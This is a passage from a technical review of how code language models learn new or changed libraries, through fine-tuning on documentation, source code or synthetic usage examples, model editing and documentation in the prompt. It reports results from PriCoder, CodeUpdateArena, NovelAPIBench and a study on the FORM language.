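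The training data was either the docstring of the changed function or two solved problems that used the change. The solved problems were shown twice and mixed with two examples for another function. For comparison, the model without this training was given the docstring in its prompt. The scores are pass@1 in percent.

| Model | No information | Trained on the docstring | Trained on usage examples | Docstring in the prompt |
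|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2.9 | 3.1 | 27.7 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 29.4 | 11.8 |

Training on the docstring barely helped, even though the docstring described only one change to a function the model could already use. The same docstring helped when it was in the prompt, so it contained usable information. Two usage examples helped much more than the docstring did in either case. A developer has the docstring on the day of a release, but someone still has to write the examples.

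Editing methods designed for facts have also had trouble with code. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on three code models, and all six did poorly when the request was reworded. GRACE was the most accurate. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores corrections in a separate table, applying one when the model's internal state is close enough to a stored state. GRACE gave the corrected code for the original request but almost never for a rewording. Li and colleagues extended it with a component that recognises requests with the same meaning. This version, A-GRACE, reproduced the corrected code exactly for 76.63% of the reworded requests.

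Recognising a reworded request is still much easier than using a changed function in a new program. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested the harder task with 140 artificial changes to Python functions. For example, `tuple` became `create_tuple`, and `isinstance` took its arguments in the opposite order. The editing methods used programs that called the changed function correctly, not documentation. The test problems were new, and the models had solved all of them with the old functions.

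On problems where the model had originally used the function that was later changed, A-GRACE found a passing program within five attempts 34% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. But only 15% to 17% of the problems had a passing program that used the changed function correctly. In the other solved problems, the passing programs worked without using it correctly. Fine-tuning a small part of the weights gave similar results, at 17% to 18%. Chhetri and colleagues also wrote problems that can't be solved without the changed function. The three models had solved 40%, 70% and 80% of these before the change, and no method got any of them above 20% afterwards. All the scores on this test are multiples of ten, which suggests that it had only about ten problems.

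A new library involves hundreds of functions, so many edits also have to work together in one model. When Chhetri and colleagues applied the changes one after another to the same model, MEMIT left all three models unable to solve any problems, including those that involved no changed function. Another method, PMET, left one model writing "defdefdef". GRACE did best, keeping 81% to 95% of the unrelated problems solvable, probably because it doesn't change the model's weights.

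These editing tests are harder than learning a new library in one respect, because the model has to override usage it learned from millions of programs, while a new function has no earlier usage to override. But they are also easier in another respect, because the model already knows what `tuple` is for.

### Wrong target, too few restatements or lost skill

These failures could have three causes. The training may teach the wrong behaviour, such as implementing functions when the task is to call them. The training data may present each fact in too few forms. Or the training may damage skills the model already had.

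*CodeUpdateArena* provides the best test of the first one because it varies only the training text and keeps the model, the change and the problems the same. The advantage of usage examples could still come from practice with the problem format, so Liu, Pandit and colleagues also trained the newer DeepSeek model only on examples for unrelated changes. On a smaller set of problems, this raised its score from 2.6% to 9.6%, while the usual mixture raised it to 34.8%. Practice with the format therefore explains part of the gain, but far from all of it.

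The evidence on source code is less direct. With the same models and LoRA settings, Zhang and colleagues got large improvements from synthetic programs that call the library, but they used thousands of them, so the two training sets probably differed in size as well as kind. For KOCO-Bench, Jiang and colleagues had another model write a requirement for each function in the corpora, then trained Qwen on the pairs of requirement and code. Similar pairs hurt Qwen in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but here the share of functions it solved rose slightly, from 7.5% to 8.9%, and on software agents it rose from 3.9% to 13.5%. In KOCO-Bench, a model writes the body of a function from its description, which is the same task these pairs train. The results fit the idea that training has to match the task, though the libraries and training settings also differed.

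The cyclopts experiment supports the second explanation, but its longer corpus also repeated each signature more often. Liu, Lu and colleagues separated the effects of varied wording and repetition using 10,000 made-up facts. After training on each fact 24 times in the same words, the 1.7-billion-weight model recalled 22% to 24% of them. With four wordings repeated six times each, it recalled 31.1%, and with four wordings repeated 24 times each, 91.7%. Varied wording improved recall even with the same amount of training, and repeating each wording more often improved it far more.

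Training a model to retrieve facts in different ways may be an alternative to restating every fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares two models that learned the same facts from plain statements. Both could complete those statements almost perfectly, but the one with earlier training on other ways of asking for facts was much better at answering new kinds of request, including kinds that neither model had been trained on. The same difference appeared with LoRA. If this carries over to APIs, a model that first practised turning documentation into calls on well-known libraries might need fewer examples for a new one. However, these experiments measure recall of facts, and none tests whether more wordings of a docstring lead to working programs. The first two explanations also overlap, since a usage example restates the documentation in the form that the task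 requires.

In *CodeUpdateArena*, training on docstrings lowered the three models' HumanEval scores by 9 to 11 percentage points, but this loss of skill doesn't explain why the training failed. Liu, Pandit and colleagues also counted every correct solution to their own problems, with or without the new feature, and the trained models did about as well as before. CodeLlama went from 28.4% to 28.0%, and the older DeepSeek model from 30.3% to 33.5%. The models could still program well enough for these problems, but they didn't use the new feature. Training on usage examples raised the older DeepSeek model's HumanEval score from 49.3% to 52.5%, but lowered the other two models' scores by more than 20 points.

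Damage is a better candidate explanation for the collapse after training on source code. A control by Zhang and colleagues shows that LoRA training with these settings doesn't generally cause such a collapse. When they trained Qwen on 20,000 synthetic programs for ndonnx, its score on numba-cuda fell from 16.04% to 12.57%, whereas training on numba-cuda's own source code lowered it to 2.41%. The source code was therefore especially harmful, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model lost general coding skill or only learned to answer requests in the style of library code. They tested the source-trained models only on the two libraries, and a test on HumanEval would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities. Another result favours the second one. Qwen's score also fell sharply when they put the source code of the needed numba-cuda functions in its prompt, next to the documentation,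 even though its weights hadn't changed.

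## Turning documentation into tested training examples

Programs that call a library have made better training data than its documentation or source code, but a new library comes with few of them. A model with the documentation in its prompt can write more by inventing tasks and programs that solve them. Experimenters can run each program to see whether it works. They then fine-tune the model on the tasks and programs without the documentation, so it has to learn the library's calls.

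Simply asking a model for such examples gives poor ones. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete documentation of ndonnx and had it write 200 tasks with solutions. They found obvious runtime errors in 46% of the solutions, often because the model had called functions that don't exist. The tasks were also too easy. Of the 200 solutions, 74% used fewer than four APIs, while the tasks in the ndonnx benchmark need 4.6 on average. Their method, PriCoder, tries to fix both problems.

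### How PriCoder writes and checks its examples

PriCoder starts from the signature and description of each function in the library. It picks between one and five functions at random and asks the model for a task and a program that uses them, though the model may leave out a function that doesn't fit. To cover the whole library, PriCoder gives each function the weight

w = 1 / (c + 1)^0.7,

where c is the number of accepted examples that already use it. A function with nine accepted examples has about a fifth of the weight of one with none. An earlier method, described in *API-guided Dataset Synthesis to Finetune Large Code Models* (2024), also relied on API coverage, but to select examples from existing datasets.

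Once there are enough of these initial examples, PriCoder picks two or three at a time and asks the model to merge them into one task. For TorchData, one example might keep the even numbers in a stream and another might take the first three elements. The merged task would ask for the first three even numbers:

```python
dp = IterableWrapper(range(10))
result = list(dp.filter(lambda n: n % 2 == 0).header(3))   # [0, 2, 4]
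```

Here the output of one call feeds into the next. Merged examples can be merged again. The final training sets contained two merged examples for every initial one.

Each new example has to pass three checks. A parser first rejects programs with syntax errors. The model then writes at least three unit tests, and the program must pass all of them. Finally, a language model judges whether the task is realistic and clear, and whether the program does what the task asks. PriCoder deletes an example as soon as it fails a check, so the example's mistakes can't spread through later merges.

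In the main experiments, each model wrote its own training data, so none learned from a stronger model's programs. The table gives the percentage of ndonnx examples that passed each check, out of those that reached it. The last column is the product of these three percentages.

| Model | Parses | Passes its tests | Accepted by the judge | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.9 | 43.7 | 97.6 | 42 |
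| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2 | 21.3 | 96.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 85.6 | 14.9 | 98.0 | 13 |

Running the programs accounted for most of the rejections. Some of the rejected programs may have been correct, because the model that wrote them also wrote the tests, and could get those wrong too. On average, the tests ran only 56% to 59% of a program's lines. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 examples that the judge had accepted and found 99 of them valid. Of 100 it had rejected, 14 were valid.

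### Results on ndonnx and numba-cuda

To test the trained models, five programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda by hand, with about nine unit tests per task. They left out tasks that a single obvious call or plain Python could solve, and didn't copy examples from the documentation. Two people reviewed each task, and someone wrote a working solution to make sure it was possible.

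Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each library, using 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. The models had no access to documentation during the test. All scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Model and library | Passes the tests, before | after | Runs without an error, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ndonnx | 23.37 | 47.99 | 28.52 | 55.86 |
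| Qwen, numba-cuda | 16.04 | 35.61 | 26.74 | 56.47 |
| DeepSeek, ndonnx | 20.36 | 48.17 | 25.74 | 61.72 |
| DeepSeek, numba-cuda | 10.59 | 24.12 | 22.25 | 52.73 |
| Llama, ndonnx | 15.86 | 32.31 | 23.14 | 50.18 |
| Llama, numba-cuda | 8.13 | 23.58 | 22.78 | 65.94 |

The success rate at least doubled in every row, even though the same training settings had made Qwen and Llama worse when they were trained on the libraries' source code. The models still failed more than half of the tasks. After training, about two thirds of Llama's numba-cuda programs ran, but fewer than a quarter gave the right results, so it had learned to write valid calls much better than it had learned to solve the tasks. Four repetitions of the whole process for Qwen on ndonnx, each with newly written examples, averaged 47.8%, so the improvement didn't depend on one lucky run.

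To check whether the models improved because some training examples resembled the test tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed the examples closest to the benchmark, about 8% of the total, and retrained Qwen. It scored 46.63% on ndonnx, compared with 46.75% when they removed the same number of examples at random instead.

Practice with the task format doesn't explain the improvement either. Qwen scored 23.55% on ndonnx after training on the numba-cuda examples, almost the same as with no training, and Llama's score fell from 15.86% to 12.66%. Both models also got worse on numba-cuda after training on the ndonnx examples. The training therefore taught the models to use one particular library, not new libraries in general, so a company would have to repeat it for each of its libraries.

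The training did little damage to the models' ordinary coding ability. On HumanEval and MBPP, which need neither ndonnx nor numba-cuda, most of the trained models scored within three percentage points of the originals. DeepSeek had the two largest drops, 6.1 points on HumanEval after the ndonnx training and 6.4 points on MBPP after the numba-cuda training.

But training was not always the best option. The untrained Qwen solved 52.60% of the ndonnx tasks when its prompt contained the documentation for exactly the functions needed, compared with 47.99% after training. In the other five rows of the table, the trained models did better without documentation than the untrained ones did with it. Supplying exactly the right pages is also idealised, since someone first has to know which functions a task needs.

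The synthetic examples also help without training. When Zhang and colleagues put the four examples closest to each task in the prompt, the untrained Qwen solved 41.89% of the ndonnx tasks and 30.96% of the numba-cuda tasks. This gave Qwen about three quarters of the improvement it got from training, though Llama benefited less. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning small models on synthetic exercises with LoRA helped more than putting examples in the prompt, in this case for the well-known libraries scikit-learn and OpenCV.

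### Variety, checks and the training prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of PriCoder matter by training Qwen on the same number of examples from each of four versions. In the direct versions, the model wrote examples from the full documentation, without PriCoder choosing functions or merging anything. The HumanEval column is for the models trained on numba-cuda examples.

| Training examples | ndonnx | numba-cuda | HumanEval |
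|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.37 | 16.04 | 85.43 |
| Direct, unchecked | 32.96 | 17.91 | 82.50 |
| Direct, checked | 44.85 | 32.57 | 84.63 |
| Chosen and merged, unchecked | 43.85 | 28.45 | 82.13 |
| Chosen and merged, checked | 47.99 | 35.61 | 84.02 |

Most of PriCoder's improvement came without checking the examples. On ndonnx, the unchecked version gained 20.5 of the full method's 24.6 points, even though more than half of Qwen's examples would have failed the checks. On numba-cuda, it gained 12.4 of 19.6. Presumably the failing examples still helped because a program with one bad call still contains several good ones. The checks helped much more when the model wrote its examples directly. The unchecked direct examples used only 72 of ndonnx's 179 functions, so they had little variety to make up for their errors.

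A small training set gives much of the benefit of a large one. For DeepSeek on ndonnx, 1,000 examples raised pass@5 from 33.3% to 50.6%, while 10,000 raised it to 61.5% and 40,000 to 68.5%. The same examples can also train several models. Examples written by Qwen worked at least as well for Llama as Llama's own, and they raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 from 24.62% to 53.20%.

Whether the training prompts include the documentation can decide whether the training works at all. In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 268 functions of the numerical library NumPy meaningless names, so that `numpy.mean` became `zwc.kocito`, and rewrote the documentation to match. They had Qwen3-8B solve practice tasks with the documentation in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions. The model solved none of the test tasks from memory when the training prompts still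 included the documentation. With the documentation removed from the same examples, it solved 39.6% of the tasks that need one function and 11.6% of those that need several. If the documentation is in the prompt, the model can predict `kocito` by copying it, so training doesn't have to store the name in the weights. PriCoder also leaves the documentation out of its training examples.

When Yuan and colleagues also had the model write the practice tasks and tests itself, the score on single-function tasks fell to 22.5%. Standard reinforcement learning scored zero, even with the documentation removed, for two reasons. It limits how much one update can change a token's probability, which for a made-up name starts close to zero, and it penalises below-average attempts. Either feature alone was enough to prevent learning. After ordinary fine-tuning, however, reinforcement learning raised the single-function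 score from 39.6% to 54.4%.

### Examples from source code, and examples nobody ran

Training examples can also be built from source code. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, started with the source code of four libraries created in 2025, three for C++ and one for Python. To find out which functions belong together, they used the libraries' own tests, which the maintainers had written to check real uses. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model than the ones they trained, then wrote tasks around these combinations of functions, with solutions and step-by-step reasoning. It also turned the tests into programming tasks.

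Qwen3-8B solved an average of 31.5% of the test tasks after this training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model in late 2025, solved 9.1% from memory and 21.4% when a search program added similar passages of source code to its prompt. The comparison tests only one simple kind of retrieval, and Claude couldn't run its code or look anything else up.

Ou and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-weight model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The tasks that combine several functions mattered most. Without them, the score on the Python library, LEANN, fell from 55.2% to 25.5%. A model trained only on source files and general material, with no library-specific tasks, scored 10.5% on LEANN and at most 0.5% on two of the C++ libraries. Source code alone was again a poor way to teach a library, even though the researchers had placed files that depend on each other side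 by side.

The most useful filter for the multi-function tasks compared each call in a reference solution with the source code, without running anything, and rejected the example if the function didn't exist or the call had the wrong number of arguments. Without this filter, the score on LEANN fell to 39.1%, though scores on two of the C++ libraries fell by only two or three points.

In *Knowledge-Graph-Driven Data Synthesis for Low-Resource Software Development*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2025) also did not run the programs in their training examples. They generated 8,000 examples from the documentation of HarmonyOS, a fairly new operating system with its own APIs. Most examples deal with a single class or interface. The rest combine those least familiar to the model, measured by how low a probability it assigned to their methods. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 25.00% of their benchmark,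 compared with 17.59% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that did not receive this training. They did not make a version of the same data tested by running the programs, so it is unclear how much that would have helped.

### FORM, a language that models barely know

FORM is a language for manipulating very large algebraic expressions, and particle physicists have used it since the 1980s. Although it is not a library, it poses the same problem because it has a manual and a program that can run the code but very few public examples. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) compares a small trained model with open models up to 95 times its size at writing FORM code.

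The training set has 4,633 examples. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a model with 304 billion weights, wrote about 10,000 programs for the largest group, covering 16 features of the language at three levels of difficulty. Chargeishvili rejected tasks with vague words such as "suitable", programs that FORM couldn't run, and programs with trivial output. Another large model, GLM-5.2, then checked whether each program did what its task asked, which left 2,465 examples. The rest are 1,050 programs for more open-ended tasks, 43 programs from a tutorial, and 1,075 questions and answers about the language. FORM can't check those answers, so a language model did.

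Training Qwen3-8B on this material took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The larger models received the first 6,000 characters of a FORM syntax guide with every task, while the trained model received only the task. Every model had one attempt. All scores are percentages, and "matches" means the program's results equal those of a reference solution.

| Model | 664 fully specified tasks, matches | 100 open-ended tasks, runs | 89 of these, matches | 41 tutorial tasks, matches | 22 complex tasks, matches |
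|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 97.7 | 83.0 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no guide | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (756B) with guide | 67.8 | 65.0 | 5.6 | 19.5 | 59.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (756B) with guide | 75.5 | 55.0 | 5.6 | 22.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (304B) with guide | 62.3 | 48.0 | 3.4 | 14.6 | 54.5 |

The trained model has a clear lead on the first two sets of tasks, but these resemble its training data. Chargeishvili points out that the same kind of process produced the training examples and the reference solutions to the open-ended tasks, so the model may have learned some of the solutions' arbitrary conventions. On the tutorial and complex tasks, it scored about the same as the larger models or slightly below them, but these sets are too small to rank the leading models. The study excludes the commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google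 because of their cost and because their makers can change them without notice.

Without the guide, none of the models produced a program that ran on any of the 100 open-ended tasks. Yet GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash matched the reference on 7, 8 and 9 of the 22 complex tasks without any documentation. Chargeishvili attributes the difference to the complex tasks being self-contained and closer to ordinary symbolic programming. But a model that solves 9 of them can clearly write some FORM, so it is strange that it wrote no valid programs for the 100 open-ended tasks. The format of the prompts or answers may have contributed to the zeros.

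The guide helps a small model much less than training does. With the guide in its prompt, the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote programs for the open-ended tasks, and 34% of them ran. After training, 83% ran without the guide, and adding it raised this only to 88%.

### Why 83% of the programs ran and 18% matched

A FORM program can run perfectly well and compute the wrong thing. In one of the open-ended tasks, the trained model had to use a loop to build a sum of powers and print it. Its program set `E` to zero and continued with this loop:

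```
#do i = 1, 5
  Local E = E + x^`i';
#enddo
```

FORM prints only x⁵ for this program, although the code appears to add x, x², x³, x⁴ and x⁵. Each `Local E` line replaces the previous definition unless the program ends the step with `.sort` before the loop continues. The program still counts towards the 83%.

The stricter test has FORM subtract the generated result from the reference result and accepts the program if the difference is zero, so `b*b` and `b^2` count as equal. Eleven of the 100 reference solutions print no result that FORM can compare, which leaves 89 tasks. The trained model matched the reference on 16 of them, and the best of the larger models matched it on 5.

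This 18% is a lower bound on the share of correct programs, because many of the task descriptions don't specify exactly what to compute. One calls for "the coefficient of a specific term" without naming the term. In another, the reference solution multiplies the result by a symbol that isn't in the description. A program can follow such instructions sensibly and still not match the reference result. The true share is therefore between 18% and 83%, and the tutorial tasks suggest that it is well below 83%. Those tasks have a fully specified result, and only 6 of the trained model's 19 programs that ran matched it.

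The study's own comparisons also raise doubts about how much the checks contributed. On an earlier version of the open-ended tasks, 90.1% of the programs ran when the model was trained on unchecked programs from a first attempt at the method, compared with 84.2% when it was trained on the full checked set. The two sets differ in other ways, and the comparison didn't measure whether the results were correct, where the model trained on unchecked programs might have done worse. The mixture of examples had a much larger effect. After training only on the 2,465 fully specified examples, the model matched the reference on 96.1% of the fully specified tasks, but only 29.0% of its open-ended programs ran.

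### A library that runs, a capable generator and a judge of correctness

Testing examples requires a working copy of the library and whatever it depends on, which can be more than a normal installation. Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant*, generated problems with unit tests for Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, and ran a model's answers with the latest version of the library. About 10% of the problems needed access to the online service that runs programs on quantum hardware.

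They also used programs that failed, pairing each passing program with a very similar failing one and training a 14-billion-weight model to prefer the passing one. Together with reinforcement learning on further tested problems, this raised the model's score on the harder version of a 151-problem benchmark from 22.51% to 28.48%. Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion weights, scored 25.82%, four problems fewer. The smaller model had already trained on 82 million tokens of Qiskit material, including the kind of public GitHub programs that wouldn't exist for a private library.

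The model that writes the examples must also succeed often enough to make the process practical. Judging by the acceptance rates on ndonnx, Qwen needed two or three attempts for every accepted example, and DeepSeek-Coder needed about eight. On eight A100 graphics processors, writing 20,000 examples took Qwen 15 hours, DeepSeek-Coder 23, and Llama 27. Fine-tuning took less than 45 minutes on two A100s.

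Error messages can help when a model rarely writes a correct program on the first attempt. *Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) used them to produce training examples in Julia and Ballerina, two languages with little public code. When a program failed, the researchers showed the model the error or one failed test and asked for a new version. In one example, the model had to add up a number's digits in Julia. Its first program used a loop that never starts if the number is negative, and its second passed after taking the absolute value first. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on programs that passed, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. It then solved 49.7% of the Ballerina benchmark, about 45 percentage points more than before. Most of the problems came from programming contests and already had tests. Contest problems are good practice for a language's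 syntax, but someone who wants to teach a model a library has to create tasks that need the library's functions.

Correctness is the hardest thing to check automatically. A model that misreads the documentation can make the same mistake in both the solution and the tests, and the example will still pass. In the FORM study, running a program confirmed that the code was valid, but another language model assessed whether it did the right computation. Tests written by a library's maintainers are a better standard where they exist, because the maintainers know what each function is supposed to return.

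## Giving the model the right documentation in the prompt

A model has to be fine-tuned again for every new library, whereas anyone can put a library's documentation in the prompt. The model must then work out from a few pages of text how to call the functions. Supplying exactly the right pages tests this skill on its own. Scores are considerably lower when the pages have to be searched for.

### Early tests with an image library

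Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*. They had models write programs with VisProg, a Python library of 20 functions for analysing and editing images, and tried three prompts. One contained 20 example tasks, each with a program that solves it. Another gave the name, arguments, return type and purpose of each function. The third contained the functions' source code.

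One group of tasks consisted of questions about photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows how often each model guessed the answer from the question alone, without the library or the photograph.

| Model | Example programs | Descriptions | Source code | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 49.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.4 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 11.2 |
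| CodeLlama | 37.4 | 33.6 | 40.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 35.8 | 24.7 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| StarCoder | 32.5 | 5.3 | 27.3 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 did about equally well with all three prompts, so it could learn to call the functions without seeing any programs that used them. Its scores may be so close partly because the image functions limited them. Even a correct program gives a wrong answer if the function that finds objects misses one. Most of the other models did best with example programs. Llama 2, trained mainly on ordinary text, got little from source code, and StarCoder, trained mainly on code, got little from descriptions.

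GPT-4 might already have known VisProg. To check, Patel and colleagues replaced the function names with random strings, and GPT-4's scores fell by less than five points with every prompt. Llama 2 relied more on the names, and its score with descriptions in the prompt fell from 24.7% to 18.6%.

A model can also understand a supplied function and still not use it. In another experiment, the researchers gave meaningless names to the functions in known solutions to 15,000 programming-contest problems. For example, a function that adds an item to a heap became `xxqev`. They explained these functions in the prompt and told the model it had to call them. GPT-4 did so in 83% to 90% of its programs, depending on the kind of explanation, but GPT-3.5 did so in only 19% to 27%. Both models also solved fewer problems than they did without this requirement. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models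 had memorised the standard functions and had trouble switching to the replacements.

Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic about documentation in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*. They found that GPT-3.5 needed few or no example tasks once it had the documentation. One of their benchmarks also used VisProg, to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true. GPT-3.5 scored 63.4% with documentation alone. Patel and colleagues got almost the same score, 63.7%, with their descriptions, but 69.6% with example programs. Always answering "true" gives 51.1%, so the gain of about six points from example programs is sizeable.

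Documentation had a clearer advantage in a test with 200 renamed cloud-computing commands, because a few example tasks couldn't cover them all. With examples but no documentation, the model wrote `-P` for an option called `--port`, apparently copying it from the Linux command `scp`.

### Which parts of the documentation help

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the documentation separately. They compared the latest release of each of 21 Python libraries with its last release before December 2023, and listed 2,600 functions, classes and methods that were new or had a different signature. For each one, they collected the signature with a line on each parameter, a prose explanation of how it works (typically about 300 words), and the source code without docstrings (typically 26 lines). They also had GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, write up to three usage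 examples from the documentation.

GPT-5-mini also wrote the tasks. Each is a short program with some lines missing, and a description of what those lines should do that doesn't name the API. One task asks for an audio filter with a cutoff of 0.25, a half-width of 0.05 and a length of 101 samples. The solution is a call to a function from Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio:

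```python
kernel = kaiser_sinc_filter1d(
    cutoff=0.25, half_width=0.05, kernel_size=101)
```

The test software wraps this function to record its calls, then compares either their return values or their arguments with those of the reference solution. For about 13% of the tasks, neither is informative, so any call to the API is enough to pass. The test doesn't compare the program's final output, so a program can pass even if it misuses the filter afterwards.

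The main results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 1,670 tasks covering 856 APIs that the model could not use without help. The last column gives the share of programs that contain a call to the right API, whether or not the call works.

| Material in the prompt | Passes (%) | Calls the right API (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Prose explanation | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| Name only | 20.4 | 55.7 |
| Signature | 43.0 | 72.9 |
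| Signature and prose | 46.9 | 75.3 |
| Source code | 50.0 | 80.2 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 | 88.2 |
| Signature and examples | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Everything | 71.4 | 89.6 |

The 3.2% for prose explanations understates their usefulness, because that prompt didn't give the API's name. An explanation of how the filter works doesn't tell the model that its name in the library is `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`. Adding prose to the signature produced a gain of 3.9 percentage points, which is a fairer measure. Prose can be essential for a language that a model can barely write, as the syntax guide was for FORM, but Qwen can already write Python.

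Source code starts with the function's name and parameters, so it gives the model most of the signature along with the implementation. This helps explain why the model did better with source code than with the signature alone. The result also shows that text can be useful in a prompt even if it is bad training data, since fine-tuning the same model on the source code of ndonnx and numba-cuda had made it worse at using those libraries.

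Usage examples worked best by far, but some were very similar to the tasks. One example for the filter function has a cutoff of 0.25, a half-width of 0.02 and a length of 101, so the model has to change only one number to solve the task above. The similarity is partly due to Liu and colleagues giving GPT-5-mini the examples when they had it write the tasks.

They therefore had GPT-5-mini write new examples from the documentation. These examples played no part in creating or selecting the tasks. On the 1,617 tasks for which this process worked, the score fell from 67.8% to 61.0% with examples alone and from 70.9% to 65.5% with everything in the prompt. The original examples had evidently given the model some extra help. But the model still scored much higher with the new examples than with signatures (44.5%) or source code (50.3%).

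Signatures matter more when a library has changed an existing function. Such functions account for 294 of the tasks.

| | Signature | Examples | Both | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New APIs | 39.6 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Changed APIs | 58.8 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 74.8 |

The model has often learned what a changed function does and how to call the old version, so the prompt mainly needs to supply the difference. A signature includes it because it lists every parameter, while an example may not use the one that changed. In Diffusers, a function that computes position codes for image patches used to take two arguments and now has a third, `output_type`, which decides whether the result is a NumPy array or a PyTorch tensor. An example that leaves this parameter at its default looks just like the old call. It doesn't show the model that it can write `output_type='pt'` to get the PyTorch tensor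 the task requires.

The difference was even larger with the fresh examples. On changed APIs, examples alone scored 8 points below signatures alone, and adding signatures to the examples raised the score by 15 points. A model can still ignore a new signature in its prompt, as happened in 82 of the 195 failures in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026).

Liu and colleagues repeated the main test with five other open models, and usage examples helped more than signatures in all five. Larger models also made better use of the documentation, though among the Qwen2.5-Coder models the gain was small above 14 billion weights. On the tasks that the three Qwen2.5-Coder models share, the 7-billion-weight version solved 71.6% with all the material, the 14-billion version 85.0% and the 32-billion version 85.4%.

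### What fails with documentation, and what training improves

Liu and colleagues sort failed programs into six categories. The two simplest are invalid syntax and a wrong import, where the program names the right API but Python can't find it. The other four are calling the wrong API or none, wrong arguments, data of the wrong shape or type, and errors in the surrounding program. GPT-5-mini did most of the sorting and agreed with human reviewers on about 84% of the failures.

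In one failure, the model had the complete documentation for SciPy's `black_tophat` in its prompt but still passed the function an `axis` parameter, which it doesn't have. In another, the model called a pandas function correctly and got back a set, then tried to use the set to select columns from a table, which pandas doesn't allow. The documentation could have prevented the first error, but avoiding the second also requires some knowledge of ordinary pandas.

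They next tested whether training on other APIs makes a model better at using documentation. They fine-tuned Qwen on 1,502 tasks covering 722 APIs, then tested it on 348 tasks covering 178 other APIs. Ordinary fine-tuning used the tasks and their solutions, without documentation. A second method, RAFT, also put documentation in the training prompts, usually the right entry mixed with two irrelevant ones. The table gives the percentage of test tasks with each outcome when the prompt contained all the material on the needed API.

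| Outcome | Untrained | Fine-tuned | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 71.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong API or none | 9.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Wrong import | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Invalid syntax | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wrong arguments | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Wrong shape or type of data | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Error in the surrounding program | 10.6 | 10.1 | 7.8 |

Without documentation, the fine-tuned model solved 2.3% of the test tasks and the RAFT model 1.7%, because neither had trained on these APIs. The experiment tests whether practice makes a model better at working from documentation, and the results clearly show that it does.

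The gain may not come mainly from better reading, though, because ordinary fine-tuning gave most of it without any documentation in the training prompts. The model probably learned what kind of answer the tasks call for, especially to call a library function instead of writing its own code. It wrote its own version in 24 of the 348 tasks before training and in one afterwards. For example, DeepChem, a chemistry library, has a function that removes chosen entries from a dictionary and returns them. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote its own code to remove the entries, and afterwards it called the function. RAFT solved nine more tasks than ordinary fine-tuning, too few to be sure that practice with documentation helped.

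Liu and colleagues separately tested how well the model could use an API from memory. They trained it on two tasks for each API and tested it on a third, without documentation. With the usual settings, it solved 1.9% of the test tasks. With more passes over the data and a higher learning rate, it solved 19.5% of the test tasks and 97.4% of the tasks it had trained on. Without this training, the model solved 65.6% of the test tasks when it had the documentation in its prompt.

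### Tasks that need several unfamiliar functions

Zhang and colleagues found that supplying documentation helped much less. Their prompts contained the signature and description of every function needed for a task, but no usage examples. The scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Model | ndonnx, without | with | numba-cuda, without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.86 | 30.36 | 8.13 | 13.10 |
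| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.36 | 38.05 | 10.59 | 17.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.37 | 52.60 | 16.04 | 24.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.99 | 48.58 | 35.88 | 44.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 27.22 | 37.87 | 29.95 | 39.04 |

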